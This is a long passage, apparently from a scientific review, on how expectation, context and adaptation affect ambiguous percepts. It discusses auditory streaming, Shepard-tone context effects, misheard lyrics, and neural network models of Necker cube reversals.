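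These stimulation experiments mostly measured how often percepts reversed, but whether frontal activity can favour a particular percept matters more for the question of expectation. De Graaf and colleagues' finding does suggest that voluntary control and spontaneous reversals depend partly on different processes. An expectation could bias the percept through the same processes as voluntary control, even if spontaneous reversals start within the visual system.

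### What a decisive experiment would control

A decisive experiment would change what people expect while keeping constant what they want, what they have just seen, where they look and what they have to answer. An ambiguous dot sphere would suit this, because its perceived rotation produces reflexive eye movements. As in Schmack and colleagues' task, a tone could predict the direction of unambiguous spheres, with trials ordered so that recent percepts favoured neither direction.

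In another session, the tone would predict nothing, but reporting one direction would earn a larger reward. If expectation affects perception and reward affects only answers, the eyes should follow the predicted direction more often than chance, but not the rewarded direction. In both sessions, people could report changes in the colour of the dots instead of the direction of rotation, so there would be no answers about rotation to bias. Rewards would then have to depend on answers to occasional questions about direction, and the main analysis would leave out those trials.

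The eyes can start to drift in an expected direction before anything moves, and this drift could be mistaken for an effect of expectation on the percept. The experimenters would therefore need trials on which an unambiguous sphere rotated opposite to the expected direction. If the eyes soon followed the sphere on those trials, eye movements later in the ambiguous trials would be a fair guide to the percept.

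Controlling gaze creates another difficulty, because staring at a fixed point suppresses the reflex. The experimenters could repeat the task with a fixation point and ask an indirect question, such as which colour of dots seems to be in front. If dots moving in opposite directions had different colours, assigned at random on each trial, the experimenters could infer the perceived rotation from the answer without asking about it. Attention to one direction of motion could still explain the result, so adding a demanding second task would be useful.

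The experimenters could separate belief from learned association by announcing partway through that the tones had swapped meanings. On ambiguous trials just after the announcement, a person's belief should favour the new direction, while the learned association should still favour the old one.

Such an experiment would need about 25 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the tone's effect from button presses, if the effect were the same size as in the first experiment by Schmack and colleagues and varied similarly between people. It would need more participants if percepts were inferred from eye movements, because some of those inferences would be wrong.

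## Ambiguous tone sequences and ambiguous speech

People can look at different parts of an ambiguous picture, which is a problem that sounds avoid. Listeners can still attend to the high tones or the low ones, though, so attention could still explain any bias. It is also hard to tell whether people heard something different or only answered differently, especially with speech, where experimenters often show people the words they might hear.

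### One stream or two

Most research on ambiguous sounds uses a repeating pattern written ABA-, where A and B are tones of different pitch and the dash is a silence. Kondo and Pressnitzer (2026), in *Sensory processing sensitivity is associated with state-dependent stabilization of perceptual organization*, used tones of 891 and 1,122 hertz, with a new tone or silence every tenth of a second. People sometimes hear a single stream with a galloping rhythm, da-di-da, da-di-da. At other times they hear two streams of evenly spaced beeps, a faster one of A tones and a slower one of B tones.

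What people hear depends on the speed of the sequence and on the frequency gap between the tones. Researchers measure the gap in semitones, twelve of which make an octave, or a doubling of frequency. Kondo and Pressnitzer's tones were four semitones apart. *Neuromechanistic Model of Auditory Bistability* (Rankin, Sussman and Rinzel, 2015) describes earlier experiments by van Noorden in which people mostly heard one stream when the gap was small and two when it was large. At intermediate gaps they could hear either, and this ambiguous range was narrower for faster sequences.

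Van Noorden studied only the first change of percept. Most sequences are first heard as a single stream, and a second stream emerges after a delay of up to about ten seconds at intermediate gaps. The delay can be much longer at small gaps and almost nothing at large ones. *Predictability effects in auditory scene analysis* (Bendixen, 2014) reports that in longer experiments perception keeps switching between one stream and two, over a wide range of gaps and speeds. Some early researchers had thought that it settled on two. The first phase usually lasts longer than later ones, so researchers often analyse it separately, as they do with the first percept in vision.

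Kondo and Pressnitzer played their sequence to 48 people for eight minutes. The median phase lasted 6.0 seconds for one stream and 6.1 seconds for two. The listeners as a group heard each percept about half the time. Individuals differ in how often they switch, and their patterns can stay much the same for months or years.

### A model that bridges the silences

The competition model can explain these reversals if it also explains how a percept lasts through the silences in the sequence. Unlike a Necker cube, which stays in view, a tone sequence is interrupted by gaps, and a group of neurons that stopped firing at every gap could not sustain a percept for six seconds.

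Rankin and colleagues therefore built a model with three groups of neurons. Their input comes from the primary auditory cortex, the first cortical area for hearing, where neurons respond best to particular frequencies. One group receives input from the neurons tuned to A, another from those tuned to B, and the third from those tuned to the frequency halfway between. The middle group responds to both tones, so the model counts its activity as one stream. Activity in the two outer groups counts as two streams. In the first version of the model, the equation for the middle group is:

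τ_r · dr/dt = −r + F(β·e − C₀·r − C·(r_A + r_B) − g·a + w·(I_A + I_B) + χ)

As in the visual model, r is the group's activity, F is an S-shaped curve, a is adaptation and χ is noise. The other terms work as follows:

- I_A and I_B are the bursts of input that the A and B tones produce. The factor w makes this input weaker for neurons tuned further from the tone. It falls off exponentially, so the middle group receives about 94% of each tone's full input when the gap is 1 semitone, 73% when it is 5 and 39% when it is 15.
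- e is a slow excitation by which the group keeps itself active, with strength β. It fades over about 70 milliseconds, which is slow enough to carry activity from one tone to the next and across the silence.
- C is the strength of inhibition from the outer groups, whose activities are r_A and r_B, and C₀ is the strength of the group's inhibition of itself.
- g is the strength of adaptation, which builds up and fades with a time constant of 1.4 seconds.

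While the middle group is active, it suppresses the outer groups and slowly adapts. Eventually adaptation and noise let the outer groups take over, and the gallop splits into two streams. As the gap widens, the middle group receives less input and the model produces two streams more of the time.

Rankin and colleagues compared the model with 15 listeners, after excluding one whose percepts lasted 51 seconds on average. The listeners heard four-minute sequences with gaps from 1 to 15 semitones. At 5 semitones the two percepts lasted about equally long (7.9 and 7.7 seconds). The model had predicted that moving away from this balance would mostly lengthen the phases of the stronger percept, as in the revised version of Levelt's second proposition. The averages followed this pattern, but it was far from statistically significant (p = 0.46). The researchers then changed how inhibition worked and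 made the slow excitation weaken with use. These changes brought the model closer to the data, so the final model's close fit is partly a result of adjustment.

The standard deviation of the listeners' phase lengths was 0.83 times the mean, compared with 0.48 to 0.70 in the visual studies cited by Rankin and colleagues, who concluded that noise plays a larger part in auditory reversals than in visual ones. Kondo and Pressnitzer's data make this less certain, because the gamma curve they fitted has a shape value of about 2.3, which implies a ratio of about 0.65, within the visual range. However, they left out phases longer than 30 seconds, which lowers the ratio.

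Inhibition seems to matter in hearing as it does in vision. Kondo and Pressnitzer cite evidence that each percept in this task lasts longer in people whose auditory cortex has more GABA relative to glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter. The model by Rankin and colleagues has no term for attention or intention, although both can influence which percept people report.

### Trying to hear one percept

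*Inhibition-excitation balance in the parietal cortex modulates volitional control* measured how far people can change what they perceive by trying. It used tone sequences and moving plaids, pairs of overlapping stripes that can seem to move together or slide across each other. People perceived the parts as a single group 52% of the time when they were not trying to influence their perception, 66% when they tried to group the parts, and 38% when they tried to split them. These figures combine the two kinds of stimulus, but people's control did not differ reliably between them. The 28-point difference between trying to group and trying to split is smaller than the 38 points van Ee and colleagues found for the Necker cube and larger than the 15 they found for rival gratings.

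Billig and Carlyon (2015), in *Automaticity and Primacy of Auditory Streaming*, point out that people told to influence a percept may simply become readier to report it. Billig, Davis and Carlyon (2018), in *Neural Decoding of Bistable Sounds Reveals an Effect of Intention*, tested this with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They trained a computer program on the brain activity of people listening neutrally, to distinguish periods when they heard one stream from periods when they heard two. They then used brain activity to test the effect of intention, and concluded that it changed how people organised the sounds as well as what they reported.

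This is good evidence against a pure response bias, but it does not rule out attention. Someone who wants to hear two streams will probably follow either the high tones or the low ones, and attention alone can change responses in the auditory cortex. In *Interaction of Streaming and Attention in Human Auditory Cortex*, Gutschalk, Rupp and Dykstra (2015) found that attention strengthened an early response to ambiguous sequences but not to others.

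Billig and Carlyon also checked reports using a task with right answers. They delayed an occasional B tone by a twentieth of a second, which disrupts the gallop but is harder to notice when the B tones form their own stream. People detected the late tones better while reporting one stream than while reporting two, even after the researchers accounted for the frequency gap and how long the sequence had been playing. Reports of streaming therefore seem to reflect more than a choice of answer. It would be useful to give the same task to people trying to hear one percept or the other.

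Their other experiment tested whether streams form without attention. Twelve people spent most of each sequence judging whether noises in the other ear were approaching or moving away, and then switched to the tones. They heard two streams less often than when they had followed the tones throughout, so attention promotes hearing two streams. But the second stream emerged faster after the switch than it did at the start of a sequence, so some of the processing that separates the streams had apparently happened while they were attending to the noises.

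Billig and Carlyon cite evidence that people are more likely to hear a sequence as two streams if they heard a previous one that way. Some of this link could reflect lasting differences between listeners rather than an effect of the earlier percept, as with successive percepts of the dot sphere.

### Predictable patterns

A regular pattern of sounds gives listeners an expectation without any instruction. When a different tone interrupts a series of identical ones, the brain's response changes within about 150 milliseconds, even if the listener is not paying attention to the tones.

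Early experiments suggested that predictability had no effect on streaming. French-St. George and Bregman alternated high and low tones, each with one of four possible frequencies. The order of the frequencies either repeated every eight tones or kept changing at random, and this made no difference to how well people could hear the sequence as one stream. But as Bendixen explains, and the original researchers had also noticed, a repeating order makes the high tones and the low tones predictable separately as well as together. It could therefore favour both hearing one stream and hearing two, and the two effects could cancel out.

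Later researchers made only the separate streams predictable. They might give the A tones a repeating pattern of four frequencies and the B tones a pattern of three. Each pattern is short enough to pick up, but the combination repeats only after 24 tones, which is too long for the auditory system to detect. In experiments like this, people heard two streams more often. Bendixen also mentions an experiment in which making the whole sequence more predictable made people more likely to hear one stream.

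Some of these experiments used tasks that were easier for people who had separated the streams. People performed better when the stream they were following was predictable, and also when the stream they were trying to ignore was predictable. Predictability therefore affects more than which percept people choose to report.

Predictability could increase the share of time people hear two streams by starting the two-stream percept or only by prolonging it. Suppose each percept normally lasts 6 seconds. If predictability lengthens the two-stream phases to 9 seconds and leaves the others at 6, people will hear two streams 60% of the time. The share is also 60% if predictability lengthens the two-stream phases to 7.5 seconds and shortens the others to 5, but in this case the two-stream percept also returns sooner.

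The evidence favours the view that regularity prolongs a percept once it has formed. Kondo and Pressnitzer cite an experiment in which greater regularity stabilised the two-stream percept without strengthening the one-stream percept. Bendixen argues that a cue with this effect must act late, by supporting an organisation that has already formed for other reasons. That seems likely, but the durations alone do not show it, because in the competition model a constant extra input to one population can also lengthen its phases without shortening those of its rival.

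Kondo and Pressnitzer suggest that sensitivity to regular patterns may also differ between people. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about sensitivity to noise, smells and busy surroundings had fewer reversals (a correlation of −0.56) and longer two-stream phases. They may give more weight to the even rhythm of each stream. The researchers acknowledge that these people may also report changes more cautiously. The experiment did not vary how regular the sequence was.

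### A step that can go up or down

Some of the strongest effects of context in hearing involve an artificial sound called a Shepard tone. It consists of many pure tones an octave apart, such as 100, 200, 400 and 800 hertz, with the lowest and highest fading into silence. Moving all its components up an octave produces the same tone. A step up of 3 semitones is therefore physically identical to a step down of 9, and people usually hear the shorter of the two.

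| Step up | Same step described as a fall | What people usually hear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 semitone | 11 semitones | A rise |
| 3 semitones | 9 semitones | A rise |
| 6 semitones | 6 semitones | A rise or a fall |
| 9 semitones | 3 semitones | A fall |

When the step is half an octave, neither direction is shorter. The components in the example change to about 141, 283, 566 and 1,131 hertz, and the one at 141 hertz could have risen 6 semitones from 100 hertz or fallen 6 semitones from 200 hertz. The tritone illusion uses such a pair of tones.

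Chambers and Pressnitzer (2014), in *Perceptual hysteresis in the judgment of auditory pitch shift*, showed that preceding trials can determine how listeners hear an ambiguous pitch shift. On each trial, ten listeners heard a standard tone and a comparison tone and said which was higher. In some series, the comparison started 1 semitone above the standard and rose by a semitone on each trial, so listeners first heard the standard as lower. In other series, it started 11 semitones above and moved down, so they first heard the standard as higher. When the gap reached the ambiguous 6 semitones, listeners called the standard higher on 3% of trials in the rising series and 95% in the falling series.

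The standard came first on some trials and second on others, at random, so listeners who kept hearing it as higher had to answer "down" when it came first and "up" when it came second. Simply repeating the last answer, as unsure listeners might, would not have produced this pattern. This is a much better control for response bias than most experiments on ambiguous figures have had.

### One second of context

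Chambers, Akram and colleagues (2017), in *Prior context in audition informs binding and shapes simple features*, produced the bias more directly by playing other Shepard tones, all from one half of the octave, just before the ambiguous pair. Suppose the pair moves from 100 to 141 hertz, with the usual octaves above. If a context tone has a component at 119 hertz, people tend to hear a rise from 100 to 141, because that path passes through 119. If the component is at 168 hertz instead, they tend to hear a fall from 200 to 141.

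With no context, the 11 listeners gave each answer about equally often. A single context tone biased their answers, and after about five tones, which took little more than a second, nearly all of their answers followed the context. The learned tones in Schmack and colleagues' study had a far smaller effect.

The effect depended on which frequencies listeners had just heard. They were not continuing a direction or reacting against one, because the context tones went up and down at random. The effect also appeared in 100 online participants, including some who were poor at judging small differences in pitch. Chords with randomly spaced components produced it too, so it did not depend on the odd structure of Shepard tones.

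Chambers and colleagues then tested how quickly the bias forms and how long it lasts. A single context tone of 20 milliseconds was enough to produce a reliable bias, and longer tones had more influence, up to about 160 milliseconds. With five context tones, the bias was still reliable after 32 seconds of silence, and for some listeners it had hardly weakened after 64 seconds. A sequence of ABA- tones usually needs several seconds to split into streams, and the split is lost during long pauses, so they concluded that this effect is different from streaming.

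### A trace in the auditory cortex

Chambers and colleagues used MEG to look for a trace of the context in the brains of nine people. Between the context and the ambiguous pair, they played a series of very short tones, either from the half of the octave that the context had occupied or from the other half. People's brains responded relatively weakly to short tones from the context's half when they went on to hear the step that the context favoured, and relatively strongly when they went on to hear the opposite step. The sounds were of the same kind on both sets of trials, so the trace was related to what people reported. Because the measure was a ratio, it cannot show whether the neurons for the context's frequencies had become less responsive or the others more responsive.

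To explain why such a trace might be useful, the researchers built a model based on continuity, the assumption that a sound source tends to stay near the same frequency. The model sorts the components of successive tones into tracks according to how close they are in frequency to what came before. It then determines the direction of a step mainly by comparing components in the same track.

With the first tone of the pair at 0 semitones, the second has components at −6 and +6. Without context, the tracks start at the first tone's components, at 0, 12 and so on. The component at +6 is equally far from 0 and 12, so noise determines which track it joins. A context tone at +3 starts tracks there and an octave away, at −9 and +15. The components at 0 and +6 are both 3 semitones from the track at +3, so they join it, while the component at −6 is nearer to the track at −9. The track at +3 therefore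 contains only the step from 0 to +6, which is a rise.

The model has two adjustable values for each listener, one for how far components may stray from their track and one for how imprecisely the listener hears short tones. With these, it reproduced the effects of the context's position, length and number of tones. The researchers did not apply it to the silent gaps because it does not let the tracks fade with time, so it does not explain the most surprising result, that the bias can last for half a minute.

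*Decoding contextual influences on auditory perception from primary auditory cortex* examines the effect in 662 neurons recorded from seven passively listening ferrets. After a series of context tones, neurons responded less to frequencies in the context's range. In the response of the neurons as a group, each tone of the ambiguous pair shifted away from the context, so the path through the context's range became longer, about 7 semitones instead of 6. People nevertheless hear the step that passes through that range, so they are not simply hearing the shorter path.

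Neurons that respond more to rising steps or more to falling ones gave a better prediction. When the context lies above the first tone and below the second, the rise-selective neurons near the first tone's frequency receive more of their input from the context's range, so they adapt more. The fall-selective neurons then respond relatively strongly, as if the first tone were a step down from the context. Near the second tone's frequency the imbalance reverses, as if that tone were a step up. Together these responses fit a rise from the first tone to the second, which is what people hear. After ten context tones, this method predicted the usual human percept for 95% of first tones and 88% of second tones. The ferrets did not report what they heard, so the comparison assumes that human auditory cortex works in a similar way.

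### Expectation or adaptation

The ferret recordings show how adaptation could bias the percept without any expectation. But the adaptation in those recordings faded with a time constant of about 1.2 seconds, while the bias in people can last more than 30 seconds. Fast adaptation might explain what people hear immediately after the context, but some slower process must preserve the bias. It could be adaptation that fades more slowly, or adaptation outside the primary auditory cortex, the only area recorded. A similar puzzle arises in vision when ambiguous figures disappear and return.

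Chambers and colleagues interpret the effect as prediction and suggest that the auditory system may make this prediction through adaptation. They cite evidence that the brain's response to a repeated tone drops further when the person expects the repetition. If they are right, adaptation and expectation are not competing explanations here. *Decoding contextual influences on auditory perception from primary auditory cortex* is more cautious, noting that a Bayesian account usually represents a more probable stimulus by more activity, which would predict the wrong percept here. The account works if less activity represents a higher prior, but making such choices after seeing the results makes priors hard to test.

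Under either description, this effect belongs with those of recent experience, such as priming by a picture, rather than with expectation in the everyday sense. Nobody told the listeners what to expect, and the context carried no information about a correct answer.

An experiment could test whether the bias depends on what listeners have learned to predict. On most trials, an unambiguous pair could follow the context and usually step in the direction that avoids it. If the bias on the remaining ambiguous trials shrank as people learned this rule, prediction would be part of the explanation. If it stayed the same, simple carry-over would be more likely. A single short context tone would be best, because learned cues have had only small effects in other experiments and might not visibly change a bias of nearly 100%.

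### Misheard lyrics

Some effects of context on how people hear speech may have little to do with words. A syllable halfway between "da" and "ga" can sound like either, depending on whether "al" or "ar" comes before it. *Decoding contextual influences on auditory perception from primary auditory cortex* points out that suitably chosen tones can have the same effect as the preceding syllable. Other effects require knowledge of words. Billig and Carlyon mention that whether speech sounds form a familiar word affects how people group them into streams.

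Misheard song lyrics allow experimenters to suggest particular words. Germans, for example, sometimes hear the English line "I got the power" as "Agathe Bauer", a woman's name. Beck, Kardatzki and Ethofer (2014), in *Mondegreens and Soramimi as a Method to Induce Misperceptions of Speech Content*, collected clips from 20 German and 41 English songs that radio stations had played as examples of misheard lyrics. They tested 23 German speakers in three rounds. Participants first heard the clips and said how well they knew each song. They then heard the clips again while reading the alternative lyrics. In the last round they heard the clips without the text and rated how strongly their hearing had changed.

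People reported at least a slight change for 42.6% of the German songs and 33.5% of the English ones, but a strong change for only 15% and 11%. The most effective clip worked for more than 80% of listeners and the least effective for fewer than 10%. How well people knew the song made no reliable difference.

Knowing the alternative lyrics beforehand seemed to matter much more. For the English songs, people reported a change for 74% of the alternatives they already knew and 30% of those new to them. But an alternative also counted as known if the person had previously misheard the song that way on their own, so the known alternatives may have been the easiest to hear.

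A bigger weakness is that Beck and colleagues had no comparison with unrelated lyrics and did not ask people, before showing them the text, what they heard. They also asked directly for a change in hearing, so people who wanted to be helpful knew what to report.

Giraldi, Frosolone and colleagues (2026), in *False but phonologically plausible linguistic priors induce cross-linguistic auditory illusions*, used a better set of comparisons. They tested 21 Italian students who used English every day. On each of 100 trials, people read a text for four seconds and then heard a short clip from an English song. The text could be any of the following:

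- the real English lyrics
- Italian words that sounded like the lyrics but meant something else
- English words from a different song
- unrelated Italian words
- meaningless strings of letters

In one example, people read "le galline con le spine" ("the hens with the thorns") before hearing AC/DC sing "Like a wheel, gonna spin it". They then rated on a three-point scale how well the text matched the song.

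People rated the similar-sounding Italian a much better match than any of the unrelated texts. Their ratings for it did not differ reliably from those for the real lyrics (p = 0.12). Giraldi and colleagues conclude that false but plausible text created an illusion of hearing Italian.

The ratings are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because participants were told to judge only how similar the text and the song sounded, and the researchers had chosen the Italian texts for that similarity. Someone could hear the English words clearly and still say, correctly, that the Italian resembled them. This may be why people reported at least some match on about nine-tenths of these trials, while Beck's participants reported a change in hearing for only a third of the English songs.

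The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. About a fifth of a second after the singing began, the brain's response was smaller when people had read similar-sounding Italian than when they had read unrelated words. Giraldi and colleagues interpret the smaller response as a sign of less surprise. The result suggests that the text affected fairly early processing of the sound, but a good match between text and sound could reduce surprise even if the person still heard English.

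Their most direct evidence comes from a computer program that they trained to tell from brain activity whether people were listening to an English or an Italian audiobook. When they applied it to brain activity during the songs, it classified 65% of the trials with similar-sounding Italian as Italian, compared with 45% of those with unrelated Italian, as we would expect if people heard the songs as Italian. But the researchers had averaged the recordings across participants, which left only 20 trials in each condition. That makes 65% just 13 trials, and guessing would do at least that well about 13% of the time. When they left out the trials on which people had reported no match, the 65% fell to about 55%.

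A stronger test would show some people the text before the song and others the same text afterwards. Both groups could judge how similar the words sounded, but only the first could have had the text in mind while listening. If the first group gave higher ratings, similarity alone could not explain them. Asking people to write down what they heard would also help, particularly if some sounds in the song differed clearly from the suggested words. Experiments on "false hearing", which Giraldi and colleagues also review, already use tasks with a right answer. Participants misidentify a spoken word as a similar one that fits the sentence better, often with confidence.

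### Yanny or Laurel

In 2018 a short recording spread online because some people heard the name "Yanny" in it and others heard "Laurel". Most listeners in both groups knew the two options before they pressed play, so that knowledge does not explain why they disagreed.

The usual explanation for why people hear different names has more to do with hearing than with thinking. The higher frequencies in the recording fit "Yanny" better and the lower ones fit "Laurel". According to Rouder and Haaf (2021), in *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?*, people hear different names because they differ in their sensitivity to these frequencies. A small difference in sensitivity can have a large effect when the evidence for the two names is nearly balanced. Rouder and Haaf use the case to argue that people can have strikingly different perceptions without differing in how they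 think or interpret speech.

In Bayes' rule, a difference in sensitivity changes the evidence each listener receives, whereas a suggested lyric changes the prior. A listener's answer does not show which of the two caused it, but an experimenter could vary them separately by having people read one of the names and then playing them versions of the recording with more or less of the high frequencies. If the written name acts as a prior, it should have its largest effect on the versions that are most evenly balanced for each listener. The same pattern could appear if people answered with the written name whenever they were unsure, so the experiment would also need a measure of what they heard that did not depend on choosing between the names.

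## Neural networks that settle on or alternate between interpretations

In experiments on people, researchers have to infer the percept from an answer, an eye movement or a brain recording, but in an artificial neural network they can read the activity of every unit and add or remove a mechanism to see what it does. A network that switches between interpretations can show which mechanisms are enough to produce reversals, but it is not evidence that the brain reverses for the same reason.

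### A Necker cube network wired by hand

The best-known example is a network of 16 units for the Necker cube. Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues described it in 1986 in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume work that explained thinking by the joint activity of many simple units. The drawing has eight corners and two interpretations, and each unit stands for one corner under one interpretation. For example, one unit represents the hypothesis that a certain corner is the lower left of the front face, and another represents the hypothesis that the same corner is the lower left of the back face.

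Each unit receives support from the units for the three neighbouring corners in the same interpretation. Two units in the other interpretation inhibit it. One represents the same corner in a different role, and the other represents a different corner in the same role, since a cube has only one lower left corner at the front. Every unit also gets a small input from the drawing.

Rumelhart and colleagues made two inhibitory connections exactly balance three supporting ones. We can therefore give each supporting connection a strength of 1 and each inhibitory one −1.5, and set the input from the drawing to 0.1. The net input to unit i is

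net_i = Σ w_ij · a_j + e_i

where a_j is the activity of unit j, from 0 to 1, w_ij is the strength of the connection between the two units, and e_i is the input from outside. The network updates one randomly chosen unit at a time. If the net input is positive, the unit's activity rises by net × (1 − a). Otherwise it falls towards 0.

All units start at 0. If the first unit chosen belongs to the left-facing cube, its net input is 0.1, so its activity rises to 0.1. If one of its neighbours is updated next, that unit receives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and becomes more active than the first. If one of its competitors is updated next, that unit receives 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05 and stays off. Small leads grow in this way until all eight units for one cube are on and the other eight are off. When nothing favours either cube, the order of the updates determines which cube's units turn on.

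Rumelhart and colleagues also gave each state of the network a score, its goodness of fit, which is the sum of w_ij · a_i · a_j over all pairs of units plus the sum of e_i · a_i over all units. The strengths chosen here give the following scores.

| State | Supporting pairs | Inhibiting pairs | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All units on | 24 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Two front faces | 8 | 4 | 2.8 |
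| Either ordinary cube | 12 | 0 | 12.8 |

The units could be on or off in 65,536 combinations, but with weak input the network almost always settled on one of the two ordinary cubes. With strong input it occasionally settled on an impossible cube with two front faces.

### What a hint does before and after settling

A perceptual set could be represented in this network as a little extra activity. Suppose a hint has already switched on one left-facing unit when the drawing appears. Its three neighbours each receive an input of 1.1, while its two competitors each receive −1.4. The network will nearly always settle on the left-facing cube, although the drawing fits both interpretations equally well.

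A weak set such as this hint can select the network's first percept but cannot replace an established one. Once the network has settled on the right-facing cube, each left-facing unit receives 0.1 from the drawing and −3 from its two active competitors. To come on, it would need more than 2.9 of extra input, which is 29 times what the drawing supplies.

Rumelhart and colleagues illustrate a stronger influence by giving a large extra input to the units for the front face of the left-facing cube. The goodness score then has only one major peak. They suggest that shading the face slightly might have this effect. Shading and a hint enter the equations in the same way, as they do in the competition model.

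Once the network has settled on a cube, it never reverses. The physicist John Hopfield had shown that when connections are symmetrical and units update one at a time, each update either increases the network's goodness or leaves the network as it is. Switching off even one of the cube's units would lower goodness by 3.1 points, so the network stays there. This hardly refutes Rumelhart and colleagues, who offered the network as an illustration and not as a serious account of the Necker cube. But it shows that connections running in both directions are enough to make a network settle on an interpretation, though not enough to make it reverse.

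### Chaos, or fatigue?

Nagao, Nishimura and Matsui (2000), in *A Neural Chaos Model of Multistable Perception*, used chaos to produce reversals. Chaos is irregular behaviour in a system with no randomness. Tiny differences between two states of a chaotic system grow, so its future is unpredictable in practice.

Their network had 156 neurons, one for each pixel of a 12-by-13 grid. The "ambiguous figures" were ten random patterns of black and white pixels. Each had two interpretations, which the researchers made by turning 15 white pixels black, a different 15 for each. A learning rule stored all 20 interpretations in the connections. Each neuron's output X_i, between −1 and 1, then followed these equations:

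X_i(t+1) = f(η_i(t+1) + ζ_i(t+1) + σ_i)

η_i(t+1) = k_f · η_i(t) + Σ w_ij · X_j(t)

ζ_i(t+1) = k_r · ζ_i(t) − α · X_i(t)

Here f is a steep S-shaped curve, σ_i is the input from the figure, and η_i is the input from other neurons, which fades gradually. The last equation pushes each neuron away from its recent states, with strength α.

When the researchers showed the network one of the ambiguous patterns, it switched irregularly between the two interpretations. In 200,000 steps it stayed near one or the other 1,257 times. The lengths of these stays followed a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 4.68, compared with about 3.7 for the observers in the study by Pastukhov and colleagues. Successive lengths were practically uncorrelated. The switching stopped at settings that did not produce chaos.

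Nagao and colleagues then added random noise to an ordinary Hopfield network. They found no sudden alternations at any noise level they tried, and the durations in a typical run were closer to an exponential curve. They concluded that chaos could do something that noise could not. But the ordinary network also lacked the third equation, which is a form of adaptation, so they were comparing chaos plus adaptation with noise alone. Noise with adaptation produces gamma-like durations in the competition model, so the result is evidence against noise alone but little evidence that chaos is needed.

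### Adaptation in a network that samples

Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2011), in *Neuronal Adaptation for Sampling-Based Probabilistic Inference in Perceptual Bistability*, used a deep Boltzmann machine that had learned about cubes from pictures. In this kind of network, layers of units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on their neighbours. Running the network draws samples from the probabilities it has learned, so it is a working example of the sampling theory of perception.

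The training pictures showed solid cubes in various positions, always in one of the two unambiguous versions. The researchers then held a Necker cube on the input layer and translated the activity of the hidden layers back into a picture to see which cube it represented. Within a few rounds of updates, the hidden layers settled on one cube and, despite the network's randomness, stayed there, as the hand-wired network had.

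The researchers next let each connection, and each unit's readiness to switch on, change temporarily. The rule for a unit's readiness b was

b ← 0.95 · b + 0.001 × (average activity in training − current activity)

A unit that is more active than it usually was in training slowly becomes harder to switch on, and recovers when it becomes inactive. The factor of 0.95 makes old changes fade, so b can never shift by more than 0.02. The connections changed by a similar rule. With these changes the network began to alternate between the two cubes, but its interpretation stayed stable when the picture was unambiguous. The distribution of phase durations resembled the gamma or log-normal distributions of human observers, except for a peak of very short phases, which the researchers attribute to fluctuations during transitions.

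The network had learned the two cubes, but the researchers added the adaptation that made it alternate between them. They acknowledge that a different training method led to some spontaneous switching without adaptation, though the decoded pictures were noisy. Randomness alone can therefore sometimes cause switching, depending on how well training connects the two interpretations.

Reichert and colleagues also simulated attention by weakening activity in the first hidden layer everywhere except around one inner corner of the cube. The percept favoured by this corner then lasted 25% longer on average, while the other lasted about as long as before. If the two had previously lasted equally long, the favoured percept's share of the time would have risen from 50% to about 56%. Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect this result, since attention to a place changed the percept and the network had no belief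 that cubes face one way.

A version with two "eyes" also alternated. It had learned from horizontal and vertical bars, with both eyes receiving the same picture. When one eye then received horizontal bars and the other vertical bars, the decoded picture mostly alternated between them. When each eye received a different set of vertical bars, the two sets tended to fuse, much as compatible pictures do in people.

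### Learning what counts as consistent

Mostafa, Müller and Indiveri (2015) used neither noise nor adaptation in *Rhythmic inhibition allows neural networks to search for maximally consistent states*. They compared the same network before and after learning, which makes it easier to tell what learning contributed.

The network has six input circuits and six hidden circuits. Each circuit contains six populations of neurons, one for each 30-degree range of orientation. The populations in a circuit compete, and the one with the strongest input suppresses the rest. Every input circuit has a fixed link to one hidden circuit. The hidden circuits all connect to one another through connections that start with random strengths and can change with learning.

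A rhythm shuts each circuit down between 43 and 53 times a second, and the competition restarts each time. A slow current, which fades over about 80 milliseconds, favours the previous winner. Another circuit can change the result only if it is active just as the competition restarts. Because every circuit has a slightly different rhythm, the circuits that can influence each other keep changing. Circuits that agree will go on agreeing, but if any disagree, one will sooner or later be active at a moment when it can change another's result.

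Mostafa and colleagues proved that such a network settles only when all its circuits are consistent, and that otherwise it keeps changing state without falling into a regular cycle. The proof assumes that each shutdown lasts longer than the active period of any other circuit. That assumption did not hold in the simulation of perception, where shutdowns took up only 27% of the cycle, so the evidence there comes from the simulation alone.

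During 30 simulated seconds of training, the researchers set all six input circuits to the same orientation and went through the six orientations in turn. They also synchronised the rhythms, which allowed connections between populations that were active together to strengthen. They then removed the synchrony and tested the network for four minutes at a time.

| Input during the test | Behaviour of the trained network |
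|---|---|
| One circuit at 45° | All hidden circuits settle on 45° |
| One circuit at 45°, one at 135° | Alternates between 45° and 135° |
| One circuit at 45°, two at 135° | Alternates, with more time at 135° |
| Six circuits at six different orientations | Mostly states in which all circuits agree, with some disagreement |

The hidden circuits in the untrained network disagreed most of the time, whatever the input. To measure agreement, the researchers drew an arrow of length 1 for each hidden circuit, doubled its angle so that 45° and 135° pointed in opposite directions, and added the arrows. Six circuits at 45° give a total length of 6. Four at 45° and two at 135° also indicate 45°, but with a length of only 2.

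The network learned that its circuits normally agree. This made its percepts coherent, kept them stable when the input was unambiguous, and turned aimless wandering into alternation between two interpretations when the input conflicted. No training example contained a conflict or a reversal. The rhythms that kept its activity changing were built in, as was the competition that stops a circuit from representing two orientations at once.

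The match with human timing is also partly due to the model's design. To get dominance durations, Mostafa and colleagues added a second network that slowly accumulated the activity of the hidden circuits and had only two stable states, one for each percept. The durations followed a gamma curve that largely agreed with human data. But a slow readout tends to remove very short phases whatever drives the switching, and they did not report the durations without this network.

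They describe their model as the first, to their knowledge, to reproduce multistable perception without explicit randomness, though Nagao and colleagues had done so in 2000. They offer a way to test the model. If it is right, people's percepts should reverse faster when the timing of fast rhythms in different parts of the visual cortex shifts faster.

None of this tests expectation, because a second circuit at 135° adds evidence for 135° rather than a prior. An easy test would be to train the network on 135° more often than on 45° and then give it one circuit of each. If it spent more time at 135°, it would have acquired a prior roughly like the preference for seeing cubes from above.

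### Context inside a network

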